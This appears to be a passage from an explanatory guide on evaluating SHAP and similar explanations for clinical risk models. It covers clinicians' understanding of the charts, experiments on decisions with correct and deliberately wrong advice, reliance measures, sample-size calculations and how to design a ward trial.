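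Occlusion-1 sets one feature to a baseline value, leaves the others alone and reports how much the prediction changes. For the child in the earlier example, whose risk rose from 2% to 20%, it would give the coma score 16 points and creatinine 10, where SHAP gives 12 and 6. Doctors often ask what the model would predict if a value were normal, and they can work that out from the Occlusion-1 result. But the points don't add up to the prediction. For a fictitious patient with an estimated cancer risk of 31.9%, Occlusion-1 gave 30.8 points to difficulty swallowing, 28.7 to age, 22.1 to indigestion, 17.7 to heavy smoking and 11.3 to loss of appetite, which add up to more than three times the risk. These features reinforce one another, so resetting any one of them removes much of the risk.

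After each case, participants named the most important feature and rated their understanding and trust from 0 to 10. On a new page, they chose which of four options best described the chart's percentages. One option was correct for SHAP and another for Occlusion-1. The other two were wrong for both methods. They described the percentages as the share of the predicted risk due to the feature, or as the average predicted risk of patients with that feature value.

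Most people could read the order of the bars, and 72% of the public and 86% of the students named the most important feature correctly in at least three of the four cases. They also rated their understanding of the SHAP charts fairly high, at an average of 5.6 among the public and 6.2 among the students. But when asked what the SHAP numbers meant, neither group did reliably better than guessing, which would give 25% with four options. Converted from odds, the results give a typical member of the public about a 32% chance of choosing the right description, and a typical student about 24%. Only the students with Occlusion-1 did reliably better than chance, at about 39%.

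The test was hard, and the correct description of SHAP was vague. It described the percentage as "a representative importance" relative to the baseline, based on different configurations of the other features' values. A sensible reader might prefer the option about the feature's share of the risk. But the correct answer closely matched a note shown above each SHAP chart on the previous page, so people had either not read the note or not taken it in. Clinicians don't need to recognise a definition to use a chart safely, but the result shows that people can find the longest bar and feel reasonably confident without knowing what its length stands for.

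Format affected the ratings too. Members of the public rated their understanding of Occlusion-1 about one point higher when it came as sentences instead of a chart. Among the students, who are closer to clinicians, these ratings didn't differ between the two formats. The students rated the sentences as easier to understand than the SHAP charts but did not clearly trust them more. They did trust the Occlusion-1 charts more than the SHAP charts. Rago and colleagues conclude that format often matters more than content, but their design can't fully separate the two because it had no written version of SHAP. They could not think of a way to put SHAP values into short sentences without misrepresenting them, which is a reason to be careful with written summaries.

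### A short reading check

Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) offer a practical template for an objective test in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*. They asked six clinicians to compare SHAP bar charts from two models that predict whether a man will be alive ten years after treatment for prostate cancer. Before starting, the clinicians watched a ten-minute video and answered ten questions. Anyone who got a question wrong had to read a detailed explanation before going on.

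Four of the ten questions were true-or-false questions about the task, such as whether the charts on the left and right of a slide described the same patient. The other six were multiple-choice questions about a sample SHAP chart. In the published examples, clinicians had to identify the patient's age, the treatment, the feature most important to the model, and all the features that raised the predicted chance of survival. The last question is a good one because the direction is easy to confuse. A bar that raises the prediction means better odds of survival in this model, but a higher risk on a display that predicts death.

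These questions check whether people can find information on the chart. They don't cover mistakes that could harm a patient, such as mistaking a contribution for the benefit of treatment. The questions below cover some of those mistakes. They use the child from the grouping example, whose predicted risk is 11% against a baseline of 2%. Blood pressure has one bar adding 9 points and another subtracting 7, and lactate has one adding 5.

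| Question | Correct answer | Likely wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which row has the largest effect raising the estimate? | Blood pressure | Lactate, from readers who subtract one blood pressure bar from the other |
| What does the 2% stand for? | The model's average prediction for the reference patients | This child's risk on admission |
| What would the model predict if the lactate were normal? | The chart doesn't show this | 6%, from subtracting 5 from 11 |
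| Why does blood pressure also have a bar on the lower-risk side? | The pressure has risen since its lowest value, and the model counts that as a good sign | The blood pressure is now safe |
| You learn that a drug caused the rise in blood pressure. Which bar should reassure you less? | The 7-point blood pressure bar | None, because the model has already allowed for the drug |
| How often is the model right about children like this one? | The chart doesn't show this | Usually, because the factors make sense |

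Every question should include the option "The chart doesn't show this", because offering it only where it is correct would reveal the answer. Clinicians should answer alone, as in the focus group procedure, both before and after any training.

The choice of test patient matters as much as the wording. One cardiologist in the German interviews said that the top factor in the SHAP chart "matches what I would have guessed", so they could have named it without looking at the chart. At least one test patient should therefore have a top factor that clinicians wouldn't expect, so that they have to read the chart to answer correctly.

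Asking clinicians to rate their confidence in each answer separates those who know they are unsure from those who are confidently wrong. The second group is more dangerous on a ward because they won't look for help. The team should also report each question separately, because an average of five out of six could mean that every clinician got the same question wrong by subtracting 5 from 11.

Researchers can compare two versions of a display by randomly assigning clinicians to one of them and asking everyone the same questions about the same patients. Small groups are useful for finding mistakes, but not for collecting approval. If one clinician in five would make a particular mistake, a group of 12 has a 93% chance of including at least one who makes it, and a group of five has a 67% chance. One such mistake is enough reason to change a label. Finding no mistakes is much weaker evidence.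 If all 12 clinicians answer a question correctly, the true error rate could still be as high as about one in four, so a display that passes needs a larger test before staff depend on it.

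## Testing whether decisions improve

A clinician can read a chart of SHAP values correctly and still make the same decision as before, or a worse one. To test whether an explanation improves decisions, researchers have to compare decisions made with and without it and know which ones were right. Barda tested the final Pittsburgh display this way in the autumn of 2019. Other teams have run larger tests, mostly with other kinds of explanation.

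### The Pittsburgh laboratory test

The fifteen participants were seven residents, seven fellows and one attending physician. Each tried the software on a practice case and then reviewed six children from the model's test data, as if preparing for rounds. A senior attending had picked three children who needed an urgent visit and three who did not. For each child, the doctor chose the information worth discussing with the team, decided whether someone had to see the child urgently, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

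Each doctor saw two children, one urgent and one not, on each of three screens, in random pairings. The basic screen had a description of the case, the diagnoses, and plots of laboratory results and vital signs. The "prediction only" screen added the predicted risk and a list of the model's inputs. The "explanation" screen instead added the predicted risk and the final panel, with its tornado plot and linked raw data. One answer was lost to a technical error, leaving 89.

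| | No model | Prediction only | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct urgency decisions | 69% (20 of 29) | 73% (22 of 30) | 87% (26 of 30) |
| 95% confidence interval | 49% to 85% | 54% to 88% | 69% to 96% |
| Average time per case | 8.0 minutes | 7.7 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| Doctors who would find the system useful in their job | | 33% | 93% |

The odds of a correct decision were 2.93 times as high with the explanation as with no model, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.79 to 10.93, so the explanation could have been anything from slightly harmful to very helpful. The differences in review time and confidence were not significant either. Confidence had little room to rise, because nobody rated their confidence in a decision below 3. Practice affected review time far more than the screen did, and the sixth case took less than half as long as the first.

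Even the 87% should be treated with some caution, because the correct answers came from one senior doctor's choice of cases. The model also estimates the risk of dying in hospital, which is not what the doctors had to judge. A child at high risk may already be receiving every available treatment and not need an urgent visit, so an accurate prediction could lead a doctor to the wrong decision.

Barda also compared the information each doctor chose to discuss against the information a senior attending chose. The attending had used the explanation screen, which should have favoured doctors with the same screen, but results were similar across the three screens. The doctors mentioned the model only six times across their written reasons and spoken case presentations.

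### What 30 answers can detect

The power of a study is the probability that it will find a statistically significant difference if a real difference of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. Barda calculated that with 30 answers per screen and doctors correct 68% of the time without the model, the explanation would have had to raise accuracy to about 95% for the test to reach that power. The smallest detectable difference in review time was about three minutes, on cases that took eight.

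By the same method, a test of this size would find a significant difference only about 39% of the time if the true figures were the observed 69% and 87%. Reaching 80% power would take 82 answers per screen, and the number needed rises quickly as the effect gets smaller.

| True change in correct decisions | Answers needed per screen |
|---|---|
| 70% to 90% | 62 |
| 70% to 80% | 294 |
| 70% to 75% | 1,251 |

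These figures depend on every answer being independent. In Pittsburgh, each doctor gave two answers per screen, and all the answers concerned the same six children, so one unusual child could have affected a sixth of the data. The test therefore can't show that the explanation had no effect on decisions, and it also isn't good evidence that the rise to 87% was real.

### Why doctors liked it anyway

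The largest difference in the study, between 33% and 93%, is a difference in opinions. Part of it may come from the comparison screen, which showed the prediction with a list of inputs. Several doctors found that screen overwhelming, and one resident wrote, "I'm simply drowning in the computer's output". A screen with only the risk and the baseline might have scored better. Doctors may also have rated the display more highly out of politeness to its designer.

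The doctors were less enthusiastic about speed, with only 40% thinking either version would help them finish tasks faster. One fellow would still check each measurement as usual, then look at the model to see whether anything had been missed. Barda suggests that a tool people use for confirmation will rarely change a decision, which would explain why ratings can be high when the measurable effect is small.

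Barda also suspects that the study tested the wrong decision. Doctors said they would use the model to choose which patient to see first, but the test showed them one child at a time. A risk score may help a doctor who has to rank 20 children, even if it doesn't help one who has ten minutes to study a single child. Barda adds that explanations might help in ways the test didn't measure, such as reducing mental effort or prompting doctors to look at more information before deciding.

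### Weight of advice

Some experiments avoid the need for a correct answer by measuring how far the advice moves people. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final answer} - \text{first answer}}{\text{advice} - \text{first answer}}$$

Suppose a doctor plans to order two units of blood before an operation, the system recommends six, and the doctor then orders four. The doctor has moved two of the four units toward the recommendation, so the weight of advice is 0.5. A value of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means the doctor adopted it completely. A negative value means the doctor moved away from the advice, and a value above 1 means the doctor went past it. Researchers leave out cases where the doctor's first answer equals the advice, because the formula would divide by zero.

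*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) describes an experiment with 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery. For each written case, they made a decision, saw the system's advice, and decided again. Each doctor saw three versions of the advice with six cases each, in an order that varied between doctors. One version gave only the result, another added a SHAP explanation, and the third added both a SHAP explanation and a clinical explanation.

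| Average score | Result only | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| System Usability Scale (0 to 100) | 60 | 69 | 73 |

For the doctor who planned to order two units and was advised to order six, these averages would give final orders of 4.0, 4.4 and 4.9 units. Adding the clinical explanation influenced orders about as much as adding the SHAP chart did. No version included the clinical explanation without the SHAP chart, so the experiment can't show whether doctors needed the chart once they had the text.

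The effect differed between departments. Among emergency doctors, the weight of advice rose from 0.43 to 0.69 and then to 0.83. Among surgeons, it rose from 0.48 to 0.50 and then to 0.58, but the change was not significant. The study included only about 20 surgeons, so this doesn't prove that they respond differently from other doctors. The surgeons did rate the explained versions significantly higher for usability, trust and satisfaction, so their opinions changed much more clearly than their decisions.

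Greater acceptance is an improvement only if the advice is better than the doctor's first answer. If the patient in the example needed two units, a doctor who orders 4.9 has done worse than one who orders 4.0, because the patient is exposed to more blood than the operation required. The experiment measured acceptance, trust, satisfaction and usability, but not whether the final order was right, and its abstract doesn't mention any wrong advice. The results show that explanations, especially clinical text, can make doctors follow a system more closely, but not that they improve doctors' judgement. The same effect would be dangerous if a generated summary gave a plausible but invented cause.

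### An explanation that did not add influence

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) got a different result with 86 intensive care doctors in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. The doctors chose doses of fluid and of a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Depending on the case, they saw only the patient's data, or also saw the doses other doctors had given to similar patients, the doses an AI system suggested, or those suggestions with an explanation. Different doctors saw different versions of the same patient's case, so the researchers could compare the doses they chose.

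The AI's suggestions alone shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml an hour, compared with doses for the same patient without advice. The shift was 85 ml an hour when an explanation was added. The vasopressor dose shifted equally with and without an explanation. The doctors rated the explanations poorly, at about 2 out of 5, and those who found them more useful did not follow the advice more closely.

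The explanation listed five features, much as a short SHAP chart does, but chose them differently. The AI system sorts patients into 750 groups and recommends a dose for each group. The explanation named the five features on which the patient was closest to the group's average. A measurement could therefore top the list because it was typical of the group, even if it had little to do with the dose. Several doctors commented that the listed features made no physiological sense. Because the features were chosen differently, the experiment provides only limited evidence about SHAP.

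The method may also explain part of the difference from the blood-product experiment. Those doctors gave an answer, saw new material and then had to answer again, which may have suggested that they should reconsider. The intensive care doctors gave one answer per patient. Another explanation, from Nagendran and colleagues, is that the advice alone may already have moved most doctors as far as they were willing to go.

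### Appropriate reliance

A better measure than acceptance would show whether people follow good advice and resist bad advice. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, propose one for tasks with a numerical answer. They check whether the person's first estimate or the model's was closer to the truth, and then whether the person moved toward the model's estimate.

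| | Person moved toward the model | Person did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model was closer to the truth | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Model was no closer | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

The measure depends on whether sonographers move toward the model's estimate, regardless of how accurate their final estimate is. Suppose a pregnancy is at 200 days, and a sonographer estimates 190 and the model 215. Because the model is further off, any move toward it counts as over-reliance, even if the sonographer changes the estimate to exactly 200. Cases like this are a reason to report the error of the final estimates too.

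Nicolson and colleagues tested the measure on nine sonographers and one obstetric doctor, who estimated the age of a pregnancy from 65 ultrasound images of the fetal head. They did this first without help, then at least a day later with the model's estimate, and finally with the estimate and an explanation. The explanation showed parts of earlier images that the model identified as similar, so it had little in common with SHAP.

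The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimate, and then to 14.3 with the explanation. The second drop was not statistically significant, and practice may account for some of it, because everyone completed the stages in the same order. Appropriate reliance rose from 66% to 69% of estimates, which was also not significant. With explanations, under-reliance was more than twice as common as over-reliance. This makes sense because the model's average error was only 9.4 days, so participants usually had more to gain by following it.

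The effect varied widely between participants, which the averages don't show. With the explanation, six people became more accurate, two of them by about seven days, and four became less accurate, two of them by more than four days. The participants who called the explanations helpful tended to be the ones who improved, which is the opposite of what the intensive care doctors' ratings suggested. With ten people, the connection could easily be a coincidence. Nothing the researchers knew beforehand about the participants, such as age, experience or opinion of AI, predicted who would benefit.

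A larger experiment also found that most of the gain came from the prediction. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes how 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with a heatmap added. The heatmap's extra 0.8 points were not significant. The review rated the experiment as one of eight studies, out of 51, with a low risk of bias.

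### Advice that is wrong on purpose

Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, asked 220 American clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves and made one in three wrong. One of the wrong recommendations was venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure, although published guidelines advise against this. Five experts had scored each drug for each patient as 0 (worst choice), 0.5 (fair) or 1 (best), and a clinician's accuracy was the average score of the drugs they chose.

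Clinicians scored 0.357 without any recommendation. The table shows their scores with each kind of explanation. The placebo explanation said only that the recommendation used the patient's diagnosis codes. The feature-based explanation named four items from the medical history that had supposedly contributed to the recommendation, much like a SHAP chart without the numbers.

| Explanation | Correct recommendation | Wrong recommendation |
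|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Four features | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules written by experts | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Wrong recommendations lowered accuracy. Accuracy was lowest when the explanation listed the four features, and that was the only score in the right-hand column significantly below 0.357. It did not differ significantly from the scores for the other explanations, so the experiment doesn't prove that listing features made the wrong advice more persuasive. It does show that the list didn't protect clinicians from that advice. They could have compared the recommended drug with the patient's history on the same screen, but the explanation did not prompt enough of them to do so.

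In the same experiment, clinicians who received correct recommendations did not do significantly better than those who received none, although the simulated system would have scored 0.667 alone. Clinicians who knew nothing about machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who said they were extremely familiar with it. The most familiar clinicians were more sceptical, but they tended to score lower.

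### Whether experience protects doctors

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 153 primary care doctors and 623 members of the public each review 12 photographs of skin conditions with AI predictions, some of which were wrong. Some participants saw only the prediction and the AI's confidence, while others also saw a heatmap, similar images or an explanation written by a language model. None of these explanations resembles SHAP, but the written one is relevant to any display that adds generated text.

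Members of the public had to tell harmless moles from melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. When the AI was right, written explanations raised their accuracy by 13.4 points, compared with 8.6 for the prediction alone. When the AI was wrong, written explanations lowered it by 21.1 points, compared with 14.6 for the prediction alone. The written explanations made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong.

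The doctors had the harder task of naming the disease. Wrong predictions hardly affected them, which Xu and colleagues attribute to their expertise. But without the AI, the diagnosis they listed first was right in only 11.5% of cases. A doctor who would have been wrong anyway can't lose accuracy by following bad advice, so the test had little chance of detecting harm. The AI was right about 79% of the time, yet doctors using it listed the right diagnosis first only about a third of the time. Some of their apparent resistance to wrong advice may therefore have been reluctance to put any of the AI's answers first.

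Xu and colleagues gave the same task to 320 medical students to separate the effect of expertise from that of difficulty. A larger share of students than of doctors answered correctly only when the AI did. This supports the idea that knowledge helps, but on such a hard task that group would also include people who rejected the AI's wrong answer and then guessed wrong themselves.

Doctors gained 25.8 points in accuracy with the prediction alone and 17.7 with the written explanation, but the difference between these gains was not statistically significant. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe's MIT News article on the version published in *Nature Medicine*, reports that clinicians did best with only the prediction, which is true of the averages. The written explanations did help in one way, because doctors who saw them were more confident when they were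 right and less confident when they were wrong, which wasn't so without the AI.

Some participants gave their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and others saw the AI's first. Final accuracy was about the same, but in most groups more people deferred to the AI when they saw its diagnosis first. Among doctors with written explanations, the share who deferred was 19 percentage points higher. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the prediction. This is hard to enforce with a ward display, because nurses and doctors will see the predicted risk whenever they open the record.

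Improvement is harder to measure in intensive care because doctors often disagree about the right answer. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a simulation that included unsafe AI recommendations, doctors prescribed widely different first doses when given identical information. They changed their prescription in 105 of 228 trials after seeing the AI's suggestion. Doctors whose first dose was unusual were not significantly more likely to accept an unsafe recommendation, so a hospital couldn't use unusual prescribing to identify doctors who need extra training.

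### A test for a ward display

A team with a display like the one in Pittsburgh needs to test three conditions: the patient's data alone, the data with the predicted risk, and the data with the risk and the explanation. Comparing the last two shows what the explanation adds, provided the screens are otherwise the same. The prediction-only version should show the risk and baseline clearly, without a long list of inputs that would make it harder to use and exaggerate the explanation's benefit.

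A fourth condition could repeat the earlier check with false bars but measure decisions instead of ratings. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes how to make a faulty explanation that looks real. The researchers shuffled and recombined the features and their contributions, and experts checked that none of the results happened to describe a rare but plausible patient. The clinicians weren't told that the explanations were faulty. If doctors decide equally well with the real and the shuffled bars, the information in the real bars isn't improving their decisions.

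The test has to include wrong predictions. These should be real mistakes the model made on past patients, shown with the SHAP values computed for them. Some should be too high, like the prediction for the sedated child with a low coma score, and others too low, for children whose problems the model missed. An explanation may help doctors spot false alarms but not missed problems, where the chart may have no bar for them to question.

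Making one in three predictions wrong, in random order, would give enough cases to analyse. But it may make doctors more suspicious than they would be on the ward, so the test could underestimate how much they over-rely on the predictions.

Several senior doctors should independently decide the right answer for each case, without seeing the prediction. The experiment in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* simulated both safe and unsafe recommendations. The researchers first piloted the cases with other intensive care doctors and found 93% agreement with the safe and unsafe ratings. Cases on which the experts disagree are a poor basis for scoring decisions, but leaving them all out removes the patients for whom doctors most want help. A study team could keep some of these cases and use them only to measure whether doctors change their minds.

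The main outcome should be the proportion of correct decisions, reported separately for right and wrong predictions. Suppose the explanation raises doctors' accuracy from 85% to 88% when the model is right and lowers it from 55% to 45% when the model is wrong. If the model is wrong about one patient in ten, overall accuracy rises by 1.7 percentage points. If it is wrong about one in three, overall accuracy falls by 1.3 points. The explanation breaks even when the model is wrong about 23% of the time, so a hospital can't judge the result without knowing how often its model is wrong. The severity of mistakes also matters, because missing a child who is deteriorating is usually worse than an unnecessary visit.

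Weight of advice is a useful second outcome, again reported separately for correct and incorrect advice. The test should also measure review time and the actions that follow a decision. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* compared AI advice with a standard scoring rule for strep throat, and all the AI's advice was correct. Participants recommended a confirmatory test for 51% of the negative cases when the AI showed feature contributions, compared with 30% when they used the scoring rule. The other AI versions didn't differ significantly from the one with feature contributions, so showing the contributions may not have caused the increase. But measuring diagnostic accuracy alone would have missed the extra tests.

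The sample size depends mainly on the wrong predictions, because there are fewer of them. Suppose each doctor reviews 18 short cases, six per condition, and two of each six have wrong predictions. To detect a change from 70% to 80% among the wrong predictions, the team needs 294 answers per condition, which requires 147 doctors. The right predictions would then have 588 answers per condition, enough to detect a change of about seven points. Comparing each doctor's answers across conditions can reduce the number of answers needed, but similarity among answers about the same case can increase it. A statistician should therefore simulate the design using pilot data.

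The cases should rotate so that each appears equally often in every condition, and they should come from a pool of more than six children to reduce the risk that one patient dominates the result. Doctors in the study by Nagendran and colleagues took about 80 seconds per case. At that rate, 18 cases would take 24 minutes, but at the Pittsburgh pace of eight minutes per case, the same number would take almost two and a half hours. A single children's hospital is unlikely to have 147 critical care doctors, so several hospitals would have to take part.

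A study with only 15 doctors can still find mistakes, as in the reading check. Barda proposes asking doctors to think aloud while they work through simulated clinical situations, using a more realistic version of the display inside the electronic record. A study this small would miss almost any realistic difference in decisions, so it should describe the mistakes it found and not report that decisions "did not differ".

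### Moving to real patients

Written cases, stored images and simulations leave out interruptions, tired staff and the consequences of being wrong. The insulin researchers' model was in use at a hospital, but they tested its explanations with eight clinicians on the records of 40 patients. In a live trial, every clinician would see the predicted risk, and the hospital would randomly assign wards or time periods to show or hide the explanation. Assigning individual patients would be simpler, but a doctor who had learned from one child's chart that the model ignores sedation would remember it when treating children whose explanations were hidden.

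Deaths are too rare to be a good main outcome for such a trial. Detecting a fall in deaths from 2% to 1.5% would take about 10,800 hospital stays in each group, more than twice the number in the whole Pittsburgh data set. The trial could instead measure how quickly staff reach children who later deteriorate, how often they act on false alarms, and how many extra tests they order. The software can also record whether staff open the explanation, so that if most never do, the team will know why the trial shows little difference between the groups.
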